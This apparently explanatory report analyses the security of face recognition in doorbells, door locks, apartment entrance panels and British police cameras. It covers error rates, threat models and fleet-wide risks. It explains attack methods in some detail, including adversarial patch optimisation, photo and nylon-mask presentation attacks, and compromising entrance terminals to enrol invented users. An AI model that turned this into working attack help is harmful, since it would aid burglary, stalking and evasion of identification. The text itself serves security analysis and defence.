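# Security of face recognition in smart homes and cities, and the risk of one model shared by many devices

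## How does a camera at a door or on a street recognise a face?

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces, either to confirm who somebody is or to find out. Doorbells use it to put a visitor's name in a phone alert, some locks open when they recognise a face, and police forces use it to search crowds for people they want to arrest. Hardly any of these devices learn to recognise faces by themselves. A manufacturer or a specialised supplier trains one model, which is a large set of numbers (its weights) that turn a picture into a result. The company either copies those weights into every device it sells or runs the model on its own servers for all its customers.

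Sharing one model among many devices is cheap, but one flaw or act of tampering might then affect many doors at once. In a 2022 paper, Roh and Fang discussed federated learning for smart homes, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server. They warned that one attacked model could undermine a whole city, but they did not test the claim. Whether it is plausible depends largely on which parts of a recognition system many devices share and which parts belong to a single door.

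### From picture to match

POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, divides face recognition into three steps: capturing an image and finding the face, turning the face into a numerical template, and scoring how closely that template matches others in a database. Engineers usually split these steps further.

The first step is detection, in which software scans each video frame for faces and returns a rectangle around each one, usually with the positions of a few landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. If the detector misses a face because of a hood or a steep camera angle, the later steps can't recover it. The next step, alignment, rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place in a small image of fixed size.

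A neural network turns this small image into an embedding, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers. No single number stands for a feature such as a wide nose or brown eyes. Engineers train the network on photographs of a very large number of people, adjusting its weights until photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. With enough people in the training data, this also works for faces outside that data, so a doorbell can recognise a neighbour whose photograph wasn't used in training.

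To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, most systems treat them as arrows and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, which almost any system would count as the same person, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.

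The system accepts a match when the score reaches a threshold. According to POST, some British police systems for live recognition use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same person, and the same score can mean different things in different products because each supplier scales its scores differently. Depending on the product, a match may send a notification to a phone, unlock a door, or alert officers near the camera, who decide whether to stop someone.

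A camera can recognise a person only after enrolment, the step that adds the person's face to the system. The system computes an embedding from one or more pictures of that person and keeps it as the template for later comparisons. These pictures come from different sources. A Ring owner names a face that has already appeared at the door. From 2020, Apple's home cameras could recognise people the owner had tagged in the Photos app, according to Biometric Update's *Apple adds facial recognition smart home features*. Police generally use custody photographs.

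Enrolling a person adds a template to a list and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the same model can serve a family in Ohio and a police van in Essex. A template works only with the model that produced it, because a different model would produce a different template for the same face. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to compute every template again from stored pictures or ask everyone to enrol again.

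### Checking one face or searching many

In verification, someone claims an identity, for example with a key fob or a code, and the camera compares their face with the one template for that identity. Identification involves no such claim, so the camera compares the face with every template on a list. A doorbell that names visitors searches a short list, and a police camera searches a long one, called a watchlist.

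Both can make a false match, which treats two different people as the same person, or a false rejection, which fails to accept the right person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false rejections more common. No setting removes both, because two pictures of one person in bad light can be less alike than good pictures of two sisters. The sensible setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. A wrong name in a doorbell alert does very little harm, but a false match at a lock lets a stranger in, so the lock's owner will probably accept a higher threshold and enter a code now and then.

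The length of the list matters as much as the threshold. The false match rate $f$ is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. If $P$ people who are not on the list pass a camera in a day, and the list holds $N$ faces, the expected number of false matches is

$$E = P \times N \times f$$

The number of false matches depends on how many comparisons a camera makes as well as on its false match rate. A doorbell with 50 saved faces and 20 strangers a day makes 1,000 comparisons a day. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it would give a stranger the wrong name about once every ten days. A street camera that checks 50,000 passers-by a day against a watchlist of 10,000 makes 500 million comparisons. Even at a rate a hundred times lower, 1 in 1,000,000, it would produce about 500 false matches a day, or an alert for roughly one passer-by in a hundred.

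An apartment entrance falls between these two cases. Suppose a panel by the front door holds the templates of 1,500 residents and opens for any of them. The chance that a given stranger matches at least one resident is $1-(1-f)^{1500}$. At the doorbell's false match rate of 1 in 10,000, this is about 14%, so about one stranger in seven could walk in without trying to fool the camera. At 1 in 1,000,000, it falls to about 0.15%. A model accurate enough to name visitors to a house would therefore not be accurate enough to control the entrance to a large building.

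Some pairs of people are easier to confuse than others, but these calculations treat all pairs alike. Relatives resemble each other, and models confuse people in some groups more often than people in others. In practice, therefore, the same people are falsely matched repeatedly.

Police figures look far better than the street example. In 2024–25 the live cameras of the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, produced 2,077 alerts at the 0.6 threshold. Of these, 2,067 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply roughly three million faces, so the percentage must refer to people scanned, not comparisons. At the same rate, the 50,000 passers-by in the example would produce 0.15 false alerts a day, rather than 500. If the watchlist held 10,000 faces, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about 3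 in 10 billion. The example is therefore not a forecast for London, but it shows that an error rate of "one in a million" guarantees little unless it is clear whether the rate is per comparison or per person scanned.

The Met's figure also doesn't include misses, because a wanted person who walks past unrecognised leaves no record. Only a trial with known volunteers in the crowd can count misses. POST cites a finding that the error rate of live recognition rose by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment. The causes included crowds, poor images and partly covered faces.

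The evidence on bias is mixed, and a good result for one system at one setting does not show that other systems or settings are unbiased. A 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found no difference in performance between population groups. Tests in 2025 on one system that UK police use found that black women had the highest percentage of false positive identifications, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8. Errors were frequent even though that threshold is nominally stricter than the 0.6 used by the street cameras, which illustrates why thresholds from different tests and products cannot be compared.

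### What runs in homes

Amazon's Ring doorbells and cameras match faces in the cloud. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey, Amazon (2025) said the feature, Familiar Faces, was off by default and would reach customers in the United States and Canada from December 2025. Once an owner has tagged a face, alerts include the person's name, such as "Emma at Front Door". Amazon separately told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the feature would be available across Ring's 2K and 4K devices and that processing happens "in the cloud, not on the device". The company lists encryption in storage and in transit, access controls and database isolation as its protections.

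The service has to keep data on people nobody has named so that it can recognise a visitor whom the owner may want to name later. Amazon told Markey in a letter that it keeps this data for 30 days, but told the Foundation that it deletes the data once the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days, has passed since the person last appeared. Amazon tests accuracy across demographic groups but does not publish detailed results, so an outsider cannot use Ring's own false match rate in the doorbell example.

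The Foundation also asked whether Ring could, if the police compelled it, find every camera that had seen a particular face. Amazon answered "No," which is presumably true of the service as built. But the protections Amazon lists don't include an encryption key that only the customer holds, and a server needs readable face data to compare faces. The separation between different customers' face data therefore depends on how Amazon runs its databases, and an intruder with enough access or a later design change could remove it.

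Google's Nest cameras have a similar feature called familiar face detection. The battery-powered models that Google introduced in 2021 run it on a chip in the camera, whereas earlier Nest cameras relied on Google's servers. Two homes with Nest cameras can therefore have different security weaknesses.

Apple's HomeView, a smart display that went on sale on 13 November 2026, matches faces inside the home. It recognises up to six people and switches the screen from a household view to the recognised person's messages, calendar and reminders. HomeView lacks Face ID, the system that unlocks iPhones. *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026), citing the blogger John Gruber, reports that the display recognises a user only if that person has a registered personal device on the home's Wi-Fi and has unlocked it recently. A visitor who looks like a daughter away at university would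 therefore not be recognised as her, provided the daughter took her phone with her. The display also reportedly locks a profile after three attempts with a fake face (Chawake, 2026, *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes*), which implies some form of liveness detection, a check that the camera sees a living face and not a copy.

The matching runs in what Apple calls Secure Exclaves, compartments that handle camera and microphone data apart from the rest of the system. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Apple's security team, which states that the main operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot access the data inside. According to *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (MacRumors, 2026), this work can still use the full application processor, so recognition is not limited to a small, slow security chip. These are Apple's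 own statements about a three-week-old product, and they describe what the design is intended to do.

Apple's other home products of October 2026 include a video doorbell, cameras and a deadbolt lock from LG. All have end-to-end encryption in Apple's Home system, so only the users and people they choose can read the data. *Apple targets Google Nest in major smart home expansion* (McNeal, 2026) gives December 2026 as the release date, with some items following in early 2027. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Home Collection*, the lock senses by radio that a user's iPhone or Apple Watch is approaching and opens if the device holds a home key, so it does not need to recognise a face. Apple-compatible cameras get face recognition from HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's recording service, which also has end-to-end encryption (BGR, *iOS 27 Turns Your HomeKit Security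 System Into A 4K Powerhouse*, 2026). An Apple TV or HomePod in the home analyses the video before it goes to Apple's storage in encrypted form.

Other makers do sell locks that open when they recognise a face. They usually keep the templates and the model in the lock or its keypad, because a front door has to open even when the internet is down. In apartment buildings, residents move in and out, and somebody has to add and delete their faces on every entrance panel, so the building's operator typically keeps one central list and sends it to the panels. The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of some 700 apartments in Brooklyn, proposed face recognition at the entrances in 2018 but dropped the plan the following year after tenants objected.

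### What runs on British streets

British police use face recognition in three ways. In live recognition, cameras on a van or a post scan everyone who passes and compare their faces with a watchlist. In retrospective recognition, staff search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, for a face from CCTV, a phone or social media, and an operator checks the most similar images. According to POST, forces ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, while live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales. In the third method, officers in South Wales and Gwent photograph a person and search from a mobile app, mainly when the person cannot or will not give a name. The Met is testing this too.

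Police use of live face recognition is spreading quickly. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales as users in March 2026, and Statewatch's *England* (2026), an article by a civil-liberties organisation, lists 14 by the middle of the year. The Home Office is paying for 40 more vans to add to the existing 10. Forces also lend vans to each other. Bedfordshire's, for example, went to Cambridgeshire police for use in Peterborough.

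Fixed cameras are newer. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met ran 24 operations in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts. Staff switched them on and watched them remotely while officers waited in the street. According to the Met's results, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and there were 173 arrests and one false alert. One in 470,000 is about 0.0002%, close to the rate for the Met's other live cameras, but it relies on the Met's own count. Statewatch noted in mid-2026 that the Met had not released the full evaluation and, in answer to a freedom of information request, had pointed to an annual report due around October.

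The next installation is to cover the West End and Soho, which have some of the busiest streets in the country. The Met has promised to put cameras on existing street furniture there by the end of 2026. That deadline had not passed in early December, so the installation still counts as a plan. From 2027, the force wants to add more areas with local councils, and it has set no upper limit on the number of locations.

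The Met's current practice rests more on police policy than on any dedicated statute. The force makes a new watchlist for each operation, no more than 24 hours ahead, and deletes it afterwards. The cameras run only while officers are present, and the system immediately deletes the templates of people who cause no alert. Human review after an alert matters, but it does not guarantee that mistakes are caught. In 2024 the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, and officers threatened him with arrest.

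Few companies supply these systems. POST lists NEC, Cognitec and Idemia among the main suppliers to UK police forces. Two forces with the same supplier may use different versions of its model or different thresholds, but a country with 43 regional forces still has far fewer than 43 independent ways of recognising a face.

### What the devices have in common

All devices that depend on the same model, supplier, key or cloud service form a fleet, and fleets differ in what ties them together.

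| System | Where matching runs | What many devices share |
|---|---|---|
| Ring Familiar Faces | Amazon's servers | Model, cloud service and the databases of templates |
| Nest cameras from 2021 | In the camera | Copies of the weights, Google's updates and accounts |
| Apple HomeView | In an isolated part of the device | Copies of the weights, Apple's updates |
| Face locks and entrance panels | Usually in the lock or panel | Copies of the weights; in a building, one list of residents |
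| British live police cameras | On police systems, in a van or behind a fixed camera | A supplier's model; source photographs from national databases |

Copies of the same weights produce the same embedding from the same picture, so they make the same mistakes. If a model places two strangers' faces close together on one camera, it does so on every camera of that line, apart from differences in lens and light. A false match also requires an enrolled template close enough to the stranger's embedding to pass the threshold, so whether the shared weakness lets anyone in depends on the threshold and on whom each household has enrolled.

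A cloud service may run only one version of the model. This has an advantage over copying the weights into every product, because the owner of a doorbell cannot extract the model from the device and study it. But an intruder on the servers, or a bad update to them, can affect all customers.

Devices that match faces locally are linked less visibly, through software updates. They install new software from the manufacturer, including new model weights, if it carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. One key is commonly used for a whole product line, so a kitchen display can share no face templates with other homes and still install any update signed with that key.

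For the police, the shared element is largely data. The Met builds a new watchlist for each operation, so a false entry inserted into one list should disappear with it. But a false entry in the national database from which officers take the photographs would remain, and could appear in the next watchlist or in another force's watchlist.

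## Who would attack such a system, and where can they reach it?

Someone who plants a false entry in a police database has a different goal from someone trying to get into a flat, and a defence against one may not stop the other. Security engineers therefore start with a threat model, which describes what is worth protecting, who might attack it and which parts of the system they could reach.

### What is worth protecting

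At a lock or an apartment entrance, the main thing to protect is entry. Video is also valuable to an attacker, because a few weeks of footage from a front door show who visits and when the house is empty. Templates need protection because a person whose template is stolen can't change their face as they would a password. Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, pointed out the tension between this need and the fact that anyone can photograph a face. A well-designed system can't depend on faces being secret, even though a leaked face record is a lasting problem for its owner.

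A police watchlist reveals whom officers are looking for, and anyone who can edit it can send officers after the wrong person. Attackers can also gain by making recognition fail. When it fails at a lock, residents use a code or a key instead, and Adler notes that attackers often disable a biometric system because the fallback is easier to get past.

A building's entry log is also evidence of who was where. If the panel misidentifies an intruder as a resident, the log will falsely show that the resident came home. A resident can also deny a real entry by blaming a false match. Keeping the picture taken at each entry would settle many of these disputes, but thieves could then steal the pictures as well as the log.

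### Who would bother

A burglar who can break a window has little reason to calculate a pattern that fools a neural network, and would probably gain more from knowing when the house is empty. *P3CRID* (Kulkarni, Mylonas and Vidalis, 2026), a method for modelling threats to smart homes, lists burglary and stalking among the results of leaked data about whether anyone is home.

An abusive partner or former resident starts with access. They may have installed the camera, they may know the account password, and the lock may still hold their face template. If it does, the lock opens because it correctly recognises someone whose template should have been deleted, and a more accurate model would let them in more reliably.

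Insiders include the building manager who enrols residents, the cloud company's engineers and police staff who handle watchlists. Adler distinguishes collusion, where a legitimate user helps willingly (perhaps for a bribe), from coercion, where the user acts under threat. Both involve genuine faces and accounts, so checking the image does not reveal them, but an unusual pattern of activity might.

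A criminal group usually needs many victims, whether it sells access to cameras or demands a ransom from a building operator. A dishonest supplier, or one dishonest employee at a supplier, can alter a product before any customer installs it. Device makers buy hardware and software from other companies, so the altered part may come from a firm the customer has never heard of. A foreign intelligence service can wait, and may be interested in only a few people. Kulkarni and colleagues mention espionage against prominent people through devices that send data to servers abroad.

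All this is reasoning about motives and doesn't show how often each kind of attacker attacks face recognition. Kulkarni and colleagues don't estimate frequencies either. They worked through two example homes containing a smart plug, a lamp and a thermostat, but no camera or lock, and asked 12 security professionals to evaluate the method.

### Five things an attacker may want

Some attackers want the system to accept them as someone else. Others want to avoid recognition, which Adler considers clearly easier. A wanted person can make any change that pushes the score against their own template below the threshold, whereas an impersonator has to come close to one particular template. Adler added that by 2007 better algorithms had already made new glasses, make-up and facial hair much less effective as disguises.

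At an apartment entrance, an impersonator doesn't have to pick a victim. If ten accomplices each try once at the 1,500-resident entrance described earlier, with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that the door opens for at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1500\times 10}\approx 78\%$$

At 1 in 1,000,000 it is about 1.5%. Adler calls people who make no attempt at deception "zero-effort" attackers. The gang's real odds may be better, because some people resemble many others in a model's embeddings (researchers call them wolves) and some enrolled people are unusually easy to match (lambs). If the gang could identify its wolves, it would choose them to make the attempts.

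An attacker may also want an innocent person flagged, to harass them or to keep officers busy. The simplest way is to add the victim's photograph to a watchlist, or to attach a wanted person's name to the victim's template, so that a correct match by the model flags the victim.

Data thieves don't need the model to make a mistake. Neither does someone who wants to use the cameras for their own purposes, for instance by adding a journalist to a watchlist and collecting the alerts, and this attacker benefits when the model becomes more accurate. A more robust algorithm therefore helps mainly against impersonation and avoidance, and only when those attacks work by confusing the model.

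### The same error at a doorbell, a lock and a police van

A doorbell that mistakes a stranger for a known person is usually harmless, but an attacker could still exploit the error, because an owner who reads that a neighbour is at the door may unlock it from the office. If an automatic lock makes the same mistake, it opens without anyone checking the match. On a street, officers decide whether to act on an alert, but the person affected by a false match is a passer-by who never enrolled in anything.

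If the software fails to recognise someone it should know, the doorbell reports an unnamed visitor, and the resident at the lock has to type a code. Neither outcome is much use to an intruder who doesn't already know the code, since an intruder's face isn't enrolled in the first place. A wanted person on a street, however, aims only to go unrecognised.

Human review makes some attacks harder and others more attractive. Adler warns that operators get tired and bored, and that an attacker who causes enough errors can make them distrust or abandon the system. In London, too much trust seems a more likely problem. Nearly all of the Met's alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so officers have good reason to believe the next one. An attacker could exploit that trust by planting a watchlist entry. The resulting alert might even be counted as correct, since the face would match the picture on the list.

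### Along the path of the data

Biometrics engineers traditionally look for weak points by following an image through the system. An attacker can show the camera a false face, or interfere with the sensor and feed recorded images into the connection behind it. Adler describes door locks whose sensor unit contains the entire recognition system, including the output that releases the bolt. An attacker who reaches that output can open the door without showing a face.

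Malicious software on the device can replace the embedding, raise the score or override the result. An attacker with access to the template store can add, delete, copy or relabel templates. The model file determines every embedding, so a tampered model can give wrong results for chosen faces while working normally for everyone else. The update channel delivers both software and models. A cloud service may hold all of these, and an operator has permission to change some of them.

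NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by stage (training or use), by goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. The goals are to break availability, integrity or privacy. Impersonation and avoidance both violate integrity, and NIST calls both "evasion" when the attacker alters the input to a finished model, although only avoidance is evasion in the everyday sense.

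NIST lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the input at the time of use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The sixth, which NIST calls "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels on the training examples. Somebody wearing a disguise controls only the input. A dishonest supplier may control nearly everything, but a backdoor planted through training data also requires control of the input at the time of use, because someone has to show the system the trigger.

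An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from complete, in a white-box attack, to little or none, in a black-box attack. A buyer who extracts the model's weights from a lock has nearly complete knowledge. A customer whose doorbell recognizes faces in the cloud normally sees only the names in its alerts.

Neither framework covers ordinary cyberattacks in detail. NIST assigns them to other taxonomies, and Adler only mentions attacks on the underlying computers. Yet such attacks worked when Trend Micro, a security company, tested four face recognition door terminals in 2020. An attacker could get one terminal's administrator password from the maker's cloud service, and every terminal on the same customer account used that password. Another terminal sent its traffic unencrypted, which exposed a secret value that identified it to the building's server and stayed valid for at least two weeks.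 The researchers used that value to enrol an invented user, and the server copied the new face to all connected terminals at the next synchronisation.

None of these attacks required fooling a neural network. The tests ran on an isolated network with products that are now six years old, so they show how the attacks work but not how many buildings are exposed today.

Reach, the number of devices or people that one successful attack affects, generally grows as the attacker moves from the face towards the shared parts of the system:

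| Entry point | Access needed | Reach in a home | Reach in an apartment block | Reach in a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Standing in view of the camera | One door at a time | One entrance at a time, with every resident as a possible match | One passer-by at a time |
| Sensor | Hands on the device or its wiring | One device | One entrance | One camera |
| Device software | A port, the local network or a flaw open to the internet | One device, or every unit with a flaw open to the internet | One panel, or all panels with the same password | All cameras that one matching computer serves |
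| Template store | An administrator's account or a device's credentials | One household, or all customers of a cloud service | All residents and all entrances | Everyone on a watchlist, or several forces through a national database |
| Model file | Permission to change it on the device or at the supplier | One device, or a product line | One panel, or that product in every building | One site, or every force that runs that version |
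| Update channel | The signing key or the supplier's build system | A product line | That product in every building | Every site that installs the update |
| Cloud or central server | A customer's password, a staff account or a server flaw | One household, or all customers | One building, or all buildings on the service | All cameras connected to the server |
| Operator | A job, a bribe, a threat or a convincing lie | One household | All residents | One operation, or a national database |

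The larger figures in each row are upper limits that follow from how such systems are built. Different software versions, separate passwords, or a server that limits what each account can do would lower them.

Householders can do little about the lower half of the table. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that an owner can set a strong Wi-Fi password and close unneeded ports on the router but can't repair a badly configured cloud service or check the components inside a device. Buyers can look for a security rating, if there is one. The router gives some protection because devices behind it generally have private addresses that an outsider can't see from the internet, so a remote attacker has to come through the cloud, an app, the router itself or another connected service.

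### Reach and the cost of an attack

Reach alone says little about whether an attack is worth anyone's trouble. Suppose an attack takes $F$ hours to prepare and $m$ more hours for each device. The cost of attacking $n$ devices is then

$$C(n)=F+nm$$

or $F/n+m$ hours per device. With 200 hours of preparation and two hours per door, a single door costs 202 hours and a hundred doors cost four hours each. However many doors the attacker adds, the cost never falls below two hours.

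A shared model lets an attacker reuse the same preparation against many targets, but someone must still travel to each door and stand in front of it. The same applies to a backdoor that needs a trigger, even if every lock in the country contains it. Sending out a malicious update that unlocks doors on command takes almost no extra work per device, and the same is true of copying a central database. Roh and Fang's warning about a whole city is therefore much more plausible for these attacks than for a disguise, however many cameras the disguise works on.

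Most of the attackers described above have no use for access to many devices. An abusive partner wants to get through one door, and a burglar can rob only one house at a time. Wide access mainly benefits criminal groups and states, but it also makes their attacks more likely to be noticed.

### What AI tools make cheaper

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed much of the rise to software built to test defences, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC said the weaknesses they exploit are not new and that good security practice would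 prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the tools.

Such tools lower $F$ for anyone looking for a software flaw, and they lower $m$ wherever the attacker can reach the next device over the internet. They don't lower $m$ where the attacker has to visit each door in person. The NCSC's examples of what attackers can now find in minutes are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface between programs, which closely resemble the flaws in the 2020 door terminals. However, the agency was describing incidents at organisations in several sectors and gave no figure for cameras or locks.

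Its two reassurances also apply poorly to homes. The first depends on good practice, but Kulkarni and colleagues observe that householders have no security policy to follow and often postpone updates. The NCSC also said that current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but a typical home keeps no logs and has nobody to read them. A cloud provider or a police force should be able to keep logs and review them.

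The evidence from this autumn is not entirely consistent. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that suppliers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. The most likely explanation is that victims' reports took time to arrive, although the two statements may also be based on different measures.

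"Nothing new" may not remain true. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. For a face recognition fleet, that advice applies first to the template servers, administrators' accounts and update systems, through which an intruder can affect many doors remotely.

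## Can someone fool the camera by standing in front of it?

An attacker at the door can try to fool the camera without a password or a software flaw. The obvious way is to show it a photograph of a resident, and many people have already posted photographs of themselves on social media. A sharp photograph produces nearly the same embedding as the face itself, so even a more accurate recognition model can't stop this attack on its own.

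### Photos, screens and masks

Showing the camera a copy of a face or a disguise is called a presentation attack. The NIST report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) counts both impersonation and evasion as presentation attacks. The term therefore covers a burglar who holds up a resident's picture and a wanted man who walks past a police van in a silicone mask.

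The usual defence is liveness detection, which checks whether the face in front of the camera is living. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, trace how it developed. Early detectors compared skin texture with the texture of fakes, or looked for signs of a print or screen, such as odd highlights and distorted colours. Others measured the pulse in facial skin, which a printed photograph lacks. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on genuine and fake faces. Some learn only what genuine faces look like and reject anything unusual.

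Passive detectors analyse only the image, while active ones require the person to blink or turn their head. A street camera can't prompt passers-by to do this, and people carrying shopping will tolerate few such prompts at a front door. Door and street cameras therefore probably have to rely on passive detection, sometimes with depth or infrared sensors.

Testers measure two errors. The attack error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector mistakes for living faces, and the genuine-user error rate (BPCER) is the share of living faces that it rejects as fakes. Moving the detector's threshold lowers one and raises the other. If 1,500 residents each come home twice a day, a genuine-user error rate of 1% turns someone away 30 times a day, and a rate of 5% does so 150 times. A building manager who gets that many complaints will want to loosen the threshold.

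In 2023, Ngan and colleagues at NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. When set to reject 1% of genuine pictures, the best algorithms missed almost none of the printed photos and screens. Most of those pictures showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. When NIST cropped them out, every algorithm did worse, some much worse, although the best still missed only 0.5%. Against one other type of attack, even the best algorithm missed 13% of impersonation attempts. NIST didn't identify that attack, because it described only the types that several developers could already detect.

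The US Department of Homeland Security later ran two tests of complete products on phones. The first involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system let through 2% of the attacks with screens and printouts, but one let through 88%. The active systems accepted genuine users between 41% and 94% of the time, and people aged 46 or over failed about twice as often as younger adults.

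In the second test, whose results came out in March 2026, only one of 12 passive systems met the department's limit for attack errors, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Three of the six active systems met the limit. One of them stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds on average, which is a long wait at a front door. Good passive detection exists, but a buyer who picks a product at random probably won't get it. A door camera also has to work at night and in the rain, so its maker can't just rely on figures from a phone.

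An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten more than 25% of the time. These figures are probably too high for an attacker who reuses one photograph, since it will tend to fail in the same way each time, but a persistent attacker can change the picture or the screen. A limit on attempts, like the three that HomeView reportedly allows, is a simple protection.

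### Masks that the detector has never seen

A detector trained on photos and screens may fail against a type of mask that didn't exist when its developers collected their data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) notes that detectors still perform significantly worse when the type of attack, the camera or the surroundings differ from those in their training data.

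To measure the effect, Manasa and colleagues bought 28 stretchable nylon masks from a seller on Etsy, each printed with a photograph of a face. Twenty-five people wore them on the front or back of the head, and the team also put the masks on mannequins. This produced about 51,000 attack images. The team then tested five published detectors, without retraining them, on these images and 3,760 images of 100 genuine users.

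The results are usually given as an equal error rate, the error at the setting where the detector misses attacks and rejects genuine users equally often. The rate ranged from about 2% to 17% for masks on the front of a person's head, and from about 4% to 28% for masks on the back. The weakest detector's rate varied enormously with the public datasets used to train it. The same method could therefore be good or nearly useless, and someone buying a lock cannot see what data its detector was trained on.

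At least two of the five performed well against a mask that was new to them, so new materials don't automatically defeat liveness detection. The experiment tested only the liveness check. To open a door, a nylon mask would also have to resemble its victim closely enough for the recognition model to accept it.

### Patterns that mislead the model

A photograph or mask copies somebody's face, whereas an adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker calculates to shift the embedding in a chosen direction. The pattern often looks meaningless to people. A patch is a kind of adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misjudges it.

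Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, give a typical objective for evasion. Let $x$ be a picture of the wearer, $A(x,p)$ the same picture with the patch $p$ on it, and $F_1,\dots,F_N$ recognition models that the attacker can run at home. With $s$ as the cosine similarity from before, and leaving out a smoothing step, the attacker looks for

$$p^*=\arg\min_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s\big(F_i(A(x,p)),\,F_i(x)\big)$$

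Several face recognition models each score how much the wearer still looks like themselves, and the attacker's software searches for the pattern with the lowest total score. It starts with some pattern, works out how a small change in each dot would affect the total, changes the dots accordingly and repeats. Attackers use several models in the hope that a pattern that misleads all of them will also mislead the unknown one in the camera, and this sometimes works.

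For impersonation, the attacker replaces $F_i(x)$ with the victim's embedding and makes the similarity as large as possible. This is harder than evasion, as it is with ordinary disguises. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), evasion patches cut a standard measure of search accuracy from 90% to 0.4%, while impersonation patches succeeded 27% of the time on a set of celebrity photographs. The two figures measure different things, but they are consistent with impersonation being harder.

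A patch that works on a computer works less well on a real face. Printers don't reproduce colours exactly, and they blur sharp changes between neighbouring dots. Shade or sunlight changes every brightness value in the picture. When the wearer turns their head, the patch slants and moves relative to the eyes. Attackers therefore add a penalty for abrupt colour changes and calculate the patch over many randomly brightened, rotated and blurred pictures. The resulting pattern doesn't depend on one exact view, but it is less finely tuned.

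Leonenkova and colleagues showed the patch on a phone held near the mouth instead of printing it. Five volunteers tested this on a commercial face recognition camera. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% of trials with one version of the method and 56% with another, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. A blank screen or a random pattern didn't have this effect, so the phone wasn't just hiding the face. The 56% version kept the penalty for abrupt colour changes, although the team had expected this penalty to matter less on a screen.

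In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) printed a grey patch to wear on the forehead. They designed it using only the similarity scores from one model, without access to its weights. Ten people wearing such a patch walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The model misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. A second model, not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

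The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because even a plain grey rectangle defeated the second model 16% to 24% of the time in the team's digital tests, and a piece of somebody else's forehead did so in more than 60% of cases. Anything on the forehead seems to confuse that model easily. Counting frames also makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, since a street camera sees a person many times and one good view is enough to identify them. On the first model, around a third of the frames still led to the right person, and a watchlist system could raise an alert from any of them that passed its threshold.

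The patches in these two physical experiments would not have opened a locked door, because they only kept the system from recognizing the wearer. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes attacks that go beyond flat patterns, with a 3D-printed mask that can get past both recognition and liveness checks and a method that projects a pattern of light onto the face. It also notes that adversarial make-up, which researchers have mostly studied for impersonation, has been hard to make work in the real world.

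### Why enrolment is the weaker moment

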